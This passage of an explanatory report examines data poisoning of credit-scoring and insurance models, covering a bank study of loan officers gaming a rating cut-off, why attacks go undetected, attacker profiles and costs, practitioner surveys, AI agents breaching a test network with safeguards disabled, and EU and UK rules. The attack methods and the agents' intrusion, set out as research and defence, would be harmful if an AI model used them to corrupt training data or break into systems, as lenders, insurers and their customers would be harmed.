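Officers might have honest reasons to enter new figures, such as an applicant having forgotten a savings account or brought the wrong payslip. Berg and colleagues therefore checked whether the extra attempts depended on the cut-off. The number of attempts rose as ratings approached the cut-off and jumped for applications that just failed. When the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 on 1 January 2009 because of the financial crisis, the jump moved to the new cut-off.

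This shows that officers worked harder on applications that would otherwise fail, but does not prove that they lied. An honest officer also has more reason to look for a missing payslip when it could get the loan approved. Even honest corrections can bias the data if they are made only after a rejection, because officers will then fix errors that hurt applicants and leave errors that helped them.

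The later defaults are stronger evidence of manipulation. Berg and colleagues controlled for differences between the loans, customers and officers, and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts went with a 10% to 15% higher default rate, for example 4.5% instead of 4%. The effect appeared particularly near the cut-off. If the new figures had simply been more accurate, loans with many attempts should have defaulted no more often than similar loans with one.

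People with complicated finances may have both needed more attempts and been riskier in ways the data did not capture. Two further results make this less likely to be the full explanation. Default rates were higher when officers spent less time on each attempt, and inventing a number is usually quicker than finding a genuine new document. Defaults were also more common after officers reduced an applicant's recorded costs or debts, which are easier to falsify than income or assets. The bank required a salary certificate for its files, but an officer could leave out a debt to another lender without any document.

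Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) found the practice across the bank's loan officers, not just among a few dishonest ones, in a later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*. Officers with poor sales manipulated more toward the end of the year. The researchers estimate that the loan officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity (its annual profit as a share of shareholders' money) by 1.5 percentage points.

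Tightening the cut-off also gave officers a new reason to manipulate the data, because the bank still expected them to meet the same sales targets with fewer acceptable customers. A lender that responds to rising defaults in this way may get less protection than its model predicts.

### What the next model would learn

The officers manipulated the data that the bank's model scored. An applicant whose rating moved from 12 to 11 as a result ranked above applicants with the same finances whose data had not been manipulated, and the average rating of the bank's loans looked better than it should have. A bank that calculated its loss provisions from such ratings would set aside too little.

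The false figures could also reach the training data, because the bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application. Suppose borrowers with debts of €10,000 default 3% of the time and those with €20,000 default 6% of the time. If a quarter of the borrowers recorded at €10,000 really owe €20,000, that group will default 3.75% of the time. A model trained on these records would overestimate the risk of honest borrowers with low debts by a quarter and still underestimate the risk of those with false figures.

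Retraining the bank's model on the manipulated records would have the same effect as data poisoning, although the officers only wanted to sell loans. It would also weaken the relation between debt and default, much as random errors do. Berg and colleagues did not study whether the bank did this, so the effects are likely but were not observed.

The officers were like an attacker who can query a model as often as necessary. They did not need to know its formula, because they could see after each attempt whether a change was large enough. A bank could make this harder by keeping the first entry, requiring a document for every later change, and comparing officers by how often their changes turn a rejection into an approval. Limiting the number of attempts would be simpler, but would also obstruct officers making genuine corrections.

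### Why an attack might never be confirmed

AM Best, the insurance rating agency, has said that no poisoning case in insurance is publicly confirmed. How reassuring this is depends on how likely an attack is to become known. A firm would first have to notice that something was wrong, trace the problem to false records, and find evidence that someone had falsified them. It would also have to show that the model had learned from those records, for example by retraining it without them. The firm or someone else would then have to make the case public.

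A poisoned model may look like an ordinary inaccurate one. The loans in the European study were made during and after the financial crisis, so a manager who saw more defaults than the model had predicted could easily have blamed the recession, and would have been partly right. If the manager then retrained the model on recent data, the false records would remain in the training set and the cause might never be found.

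Evidence of manipulation can also disappear. The loan officers' earlier entries survived because one risk management system stored every attempt. Most officers did not know about it, and the bank's risk staff had rarely used it. The manipulation showed up as a jump in the data because thousands of officers aimed at the same cut-off. An employee who edited a few repayment records for one accomplice would leave no such jump.

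Equifax had sold its scores to other firms, which needed to be told which loans to correct, and customers could sue. A lender that found poisoning in a model it used only internally could restore an older version without telling anyone. The European bank remains anonymous even after the study of nearly a quarter of a million applications.

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm has a 50% chance of noticing the damage from a small targeted attack, a 30% chance of then tracing it to false records, a 30% chance of then proving intent, and a 20% chance of the case then becoming public. Only 0.9% of such attacks would be publicly confirmed. Even after 50 such attacks, there would be a 64% chance that none had been publicly confirmed.

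If half of all large attacks became public, the chance that ten would occur with no confirmed case would be about 0.1%. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be fairly good evidence against frequent attacks that do obvious damage, such as scrambling an insurer's whole policy database. It would be only weak evidence against attacks that change the predictions for a few chosen customers.

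## Which attacks experts and supervisors consider realistic

There are few documented cases of data poisoning, so deciding which attacks to worry about is mostly a matter of judgement. Rating agencies, reinsurers, researchers and lawmakers have all named it as a risk, and several surveys have asked model builders what they have seen. Opinions differ partly because some people judge how much damage an attack could do, while others judge whether anyone could or would carry it out.

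### Five tests of realism

An attacker needs access to the right data. A broker can alter incomes, for instance, and a debt collector may be able to alter repayments, but neither can alter both. The attacker also needs enough false records to change the model, with values plausible enough to pass range checks and comparison with other documents. The attack has to earn more than a simpler use of the same access would. Finally, the attacker has to avoid detection for longer than in most frauds, because the attack earns nothing until the firm has retrained the model and put it into use.

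The table applies these tests to five attackers. The ratings are judgements that draw on the experiments and cases above, not measurements.

| Attacker | Access | Records needed | Plausible values | Gain | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying applicant | Own application form | One to change the applicant's own score, far more to change the model | Easy if no document contradicts them | One loan or a cheaper policy | Low for small lies that nobody checks |
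| Insider | Customer files or repayment records | One for a customer's file, perhaps dozens to poison a model | Easy, because staff know what normal records look like | Bonuses, bribes or loans for accomplices | Moderate if the firm logs every edit |
| Compromised data supplier | Explanatory variables at many firms | Possibly thousands, at little extra cost | Easy in a few files, harder across a population | Large if the attacker can sell better scores | Low for a few files, high for mass changes |
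| Intruder in the training database | Explanatory variables and responses | From dozens to a large share of the data | Requires knowledge of the business | Delayed and uncertain | High if the firm compares the data with its original records |
| Attacker who feeds in genuine-looking cases | An ordinary customer's access, or stolen accounts | A few for a rare pattern, otherwise hundreds | Easy, because the cases are real transactions | Immediate if each case is itself a fraud, otherwise delayed | Low for each case, higher once victims complain |

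Many poisoning attacks look unattractive compared with simpler crimes. An employee who can edit repayment records might, for example, want a loan approved for an accomplice. In the loan experiment described earlier, the less demanding attack on a linear classifier took 42 changed labels on average and worked less than half the time after retraining. If routine checks catch 2% of edited records, they have a 57% chance of catching at least one of the 42. Deleting the late payments from the accomplice's own file takes a single edit, works at once and carries a 2% risk of being caught. Poisoning makes sense for this employee only if the accomplice's file is out of reach or the aim is to help many customers over a long period.

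Training data are usually a copy of records kept elsewhere, so a firm can compare the two and find any change an intruder made only to the copy. An intruder who alters the originals avoids that check, but customers and auditors also look at those records. A customer whose repaid loan appears as a default is likely to complain.

A single lying applicant hardly affects the model, but applicants can collectively corrupt the training data without coordinating. If many understate their rent, the model learns from the false rents just as it would if one attacker had planted them.

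### Opinions from the insurance industry

According to *AM Best Warns of Emerging AI Threat to Insurance Data Integrity*, AM Best's Imsirovic expects attacks from organized criminals who want money, insiders with privileged access, and people who want to disrupt the industry for ideological reasons. An activist who objects to how an insurer prices illness, for example, would not need to profit and might want the damage to become public. The tests of gain and detection are therefore little help in judging whether activists would attack, although activists would still need access.

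AM Best is concerned because insurers depend on outside data, ordinary security tools may not detect a model that keeps running while it produces errors, and controlled studies in other sectors show that small changes to data can distort a model. This is informed opinion, not backed by a survey or loss figures, and AM Best concludes only that the evidence may justify adding poisoning to insurers' lists of emerging risks. The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, quotes Imsirovic as saying that the financial and reputational consequences "may be profound", which is a view about how severe an attack could be rather than how likely it is.

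*AI getting hacked*, a short 2023 article from the large reinsurer Swiss Re, describes a backdoor that produces an exceptionally high credit or insurance score. A disgruntled employee might plant it with false data, or it might already be in a ready-made model that the firm adapts. This is also opinion, and the example is more convincing about access than about motive. A backdoor benefits people who later apply with the right pattern, so it would suit an employee who sells loans to accomplices better than one who wants revenge.

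Swiss Re recommends strictly controlling access, keeping models off the internet where possible, and using only trusted data, which excludes data that a firm collects automatically. A lender with a traditional scorecard could follow most of this advice, but an insurer that uses telematics to price policies could not, because its devices collect data automatically.

### What practitioners have seen

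Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, carried out an early survey of industry for Microsoft. They interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organizations, two of them in banking (at some smaller organizations, one person did both jobs). Asked which attack would affect them most, ten organizations chose poisoning and six chose theft of the model. Backdoors, which the survey listed separately, got four votes. (The published votes add up to 29, although each organization could choose only one attack.)

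The question concerned impact, so the votes do not show that the organizations expected anyone to poison their data. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning received the most votes because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. One financial technology company mentioned Tay when it explained why it worried about its product recommendations. The survey is better evidence that firms were unprepared, since 22 of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer lacked the right tools to secure their models.

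Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners about actual security incidents as well as their worries. Of the 139, about seven worked in finance or insurance. About 24 people said someone had circumvented an AI system where they worked, but only five described something that counted as an attack on machine learning, and only two of those described poisoning. One description was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

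The saboteurs needed no technical skill and had nothing to gain from the model's predictions. When a lender or insurer pays an outside company to review fraud alerts, that company's staff get the same kind of access, because their decisions become the labels for the next fraud model.

The 139 respondents reported two incidents, a rate of 1.4%. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere between about 0.2% and 5%. It is more uncertain here because the respondents were volunteers, and some may have worked with poisoned models without noticing. One respondent described a problem that looked like poisoning but was caused by a badly configured filter. A single family of malware dominated the training data as a result, which made a new model worse than the old one.

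Among respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant, the most common reason, given 14 times, was that outsiders could not access their data. In eight answers, respondents doubted that anyone would want to attack. One respondent trusted the data because it came from clinical studies that the organization ran itself. Few lenders could give this reason, since lenders get much of their data from applicants and credit bureaus.

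In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners, about 13 of them in finance or insurance, what outsiders could access. Of the 271, 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs, which a backdoor normally requires. But 39.5% let outsiders submit inputs to a finished model, so input manipulation was possible about six times as often as direct poisoning.

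The 2023 survey also compares these answers with academic experiments. In an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers, mostly about images, 13 let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data and the other three allowed even more. Grosse and colleagues used the share of training data from public sources as a rough guide to how much an outsider could alter in practice. Most organizations that answered took either very little or a large part of their data from public sources. Few took 10% to 30%, so the range used in most of the papers matches few of these organizations. The loan experiments with high shares of false records have the same weakness.

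These figures fit lending and insurance poorly in some respects. A lender could truthfully answer that no third party has access to its training data, even though applicants and brokers supplied every income in it. The 71.6% is therefore reassuring about intruders, but dishonest customers or brokers could still supply false data. The findings about public sources are also a poor guide for lenders, which get their outside data mainly from companies they pay. More encouragingly for such firms, datasets in practice often have fewer variables than those in research, so an attacker has fewer values to falsify.

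A newer survey by Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, covers only banks and consultancies but received just 14 replies, alongside six interviews. Four of the 14 respondents (28.6%) had directly encountered "adversarial risks", though with so few replies the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. That category is also broader than poisoning, and the study concerns AI tools that track cyber threats, not models that score customers.

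The interviews and replies are more informative about defences. Karaosman and colleagues found little monitoring of the AI models themselves, little testing of their robustness and little evidence an auditor could use. They also found that defenders underestimated what attackers could do. If the same is true of credit and pricing models, few firms could tell whether someone had poisoned their models.

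### Why ordinary fraud may pay better

A security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the main dangers were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Two years later, a respondent to the survey of 139 practitioners wrote that traditional cyberattacks still seemed the most common, even against AI systems. The economic argument for this view is that someone who can poison a model can usually make money faster in other ways.

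Suppose a ring of borrowers can get 200 loans of £1,000 under invented identities. It could repay them all so that the lender's model rates such borrowers as safe. At 20% interest over a year of monthly payments, this would cost about £22,000, and the ring would then have to wait for the lender to retrain the model. If it keeps the money instead, it has £200,000 at once. Poisoning is the better plan only if it later brings in more than £222,000 on average. If it has an even chance of working, a success would have to bring in more than £444,000.

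The ring might repay the loans anyway, because good payment histories would let it borrow larger sums before disappearing. But that fraud works on an unchanged model, so the ring doesn't need to poison any data.

Criminals can also profit from stolen data and credentials more quickly than by poisoning a model. Karaosman and colleagues cite the 2017 Equifax attack, which exposed the personal data of 147 million people and cost over $1.4 billion. Criminals can use such data to borrow in other people's names without attacking a model. Swiss Re mentions two people who stole $77 million through a Chinese government tax system by fooling its facial recognition. They manipulated the machine-learning system's inputs rather than its training data.

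This argument relies on incentives and a few examples, not on measured profits. It also applies only to attackers who want money soon, unlike the employees who sabotaged the labelling.

### How outside data and automatic retraining lower the cost

Poisoning makes more sense for the ring if the false records are themselves profitable. In the simulated attack on an Italian bank, the attacker did not have to give up any fraud to poison the model. The European bank's loan officers changed figures to earn bonuses, so any false training data would have been a by-product.

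Automatic retraining makes this by-product more valuable. If a committee refits a scorecard every three years, a fraudster may have to wait years for an effect, and an analyst will probably examine the data first. If a fraud model is retrained every two weeks, the fraudster has 26 chances a year, and often nobody looks at individual records. The fraudster can also test after each retraining whether the model has become more lenient.

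In their 2026 review of AI in financial technology, Zeng and colleagues consider injected cases the most serious kind of data poisoning because an attacker can submit them through ordinary channels, whereas altering existing variables or labels requires upstream access to the firm's data. They also think very few injected cases are enough for an attack to succeed.

The argument about access is convincing for lenders and insurers, which accept new cases from the public every day. The claim about numbers has weaker support, because the experiments behind it used photographs of objects and faces, artificial data with two variables, and recommendations of online services. In the car insurance experiment described earlier, even 200 planted claims were often not enough.

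Outside data lower the cost of an attack in a different way, because one break-in can reach many firms. If breaking into a single lender's systems costs an attacker £100,000, the attack has to earn that much from that lender to break even. Breaking into a supplier that serves 50 lenders for the same amount would cost £2,000 per lender. Ready-made models create a similar opportunity. Of the 271 practitioners, 48.1% used models from third parties and trained them further on their own data. This matters more for insurers that assess photographs of damaged cars than for lenders that use scorecards, because scorecards are usually trained from scratch.

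When models rely on a supplier's data, the supplier's weak security makes every kind of data corruption easier, not just poisoning. Someone who controls a credit bureau's records, for example, can immediately sell clean credit histories, which get the buyers better scores from unchanged models. How often the models are retrained determines how much of the corruption ends up in them.

### What AI agents can break into

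AI agents are also making it cheaper to break into networks. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, gained administrative control of the network's research systems in every completed run. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

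Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The two newer models had no login credentials or internet access, and they devised new techniques when they met unfamiliar defences.

The test was easier than a real attack. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A configuration error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. The simulated network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organizations now use cloud services for at least some of their security. Peter Haigh of Britain's National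 Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

For banks and insurers, the result weakens practitioners' most common reason for dismissing poisoning, that outsiders could not reach the data. If a skilled break-in costs a few hundred dollars in computing, more attackers can afford to try one. An attacker would still have to get around the safeguards and monitoring on such models, or find a comparable model without them.

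After breaking in, an intruder who wants to poison a model still has to find the table the firm will use to train the next version, which may be a temporary extract that analysts replace every month. The false records then have to agree with related records and remain in the table until training begins. After that, the intruder has to hope that nobody compares the new model with the old one before accepting it. Accomplices also have to apply for loans or policies while the poisoned model is in use.

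Agents could probably help with some of this work, such as reading a database's documentation or choosing values for false records. But the calculations were not the main obstacle, since several of the attacks described earlier took a second or less to compute. An agent cannot make a lender retrain sooner or a planted loan mature faster. An intruder with administrative control could copy the customer database, or lock the firm out of its own systems and demand a ransom, without waiting for either.

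### What laws and supervisors require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data and to inputs designed to make a model err. Developers of systems that keep learning after deployment must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

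The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new date is fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready.

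The duties will also not cover some of the models that attackers have most reason to target. The list of high-risk systems includes life and health insurance but not motor insurance. Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance* points out that the credit-scoring category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, which leaves out a bank's transfer-screening model, even though it may retrain itself on successful thefts. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would also exclude from that category a credit model used only for pricing, such as one that sets interest rates after the lender has approved a loan.

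Scoring systems that lenders put into use before 2 December 2027 are also exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly after that date. Refitting the same variables to new data may not count as a design change, in which case a scorecard could be refitted to new records for years without having to comply with Article 15.

Other rules partly fill these gaps. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025 and requires them to protect the integrity of their data and manage the risks from technology suppliers. In August 2025, EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, published an opinion on AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. These would include most motor pricing and claims models. EIOPA expects insurers to keep such systems accurate, robust and secure, with stricter controls where the risks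 are greater.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, has applied its principles for model risk management since May 2024. It expects banks to show that their data suit the model's purpose, to have people other than the developers validate the model, and to monitor its performance. A bank could meet all these expectations without simulating an attack, but it could easily add the routine comparison of old and new models suggested earlier.

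NIST's voluntary attack taxonomy classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can control, such as the training data, their labels or the inputs to a finished model. A firm using it would describe a dishonest broker as having control over explanatory variables, little control over repayments, and the ability to test the model by submitting applications. The taxonomy helps a firm describe an attack precisely, but it does not show how likely the attack is.

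None of these texts requires RGR, R*² or any other particular robustness metric, and none sets a minimum score. The AI Act comes closest to requiring a measurement, since the instructions for a high-risk system must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested it, but the provider chooses the robustness test. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Technical standards may eventually specify some, but their delay was one reason lawmakers gave for postponing the high-risk duties.

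Until then, a lender that buys a credit model should ask which variables the supplier altered in its robustness test, by how much, and whether it ever retrained the model on corrupted data.
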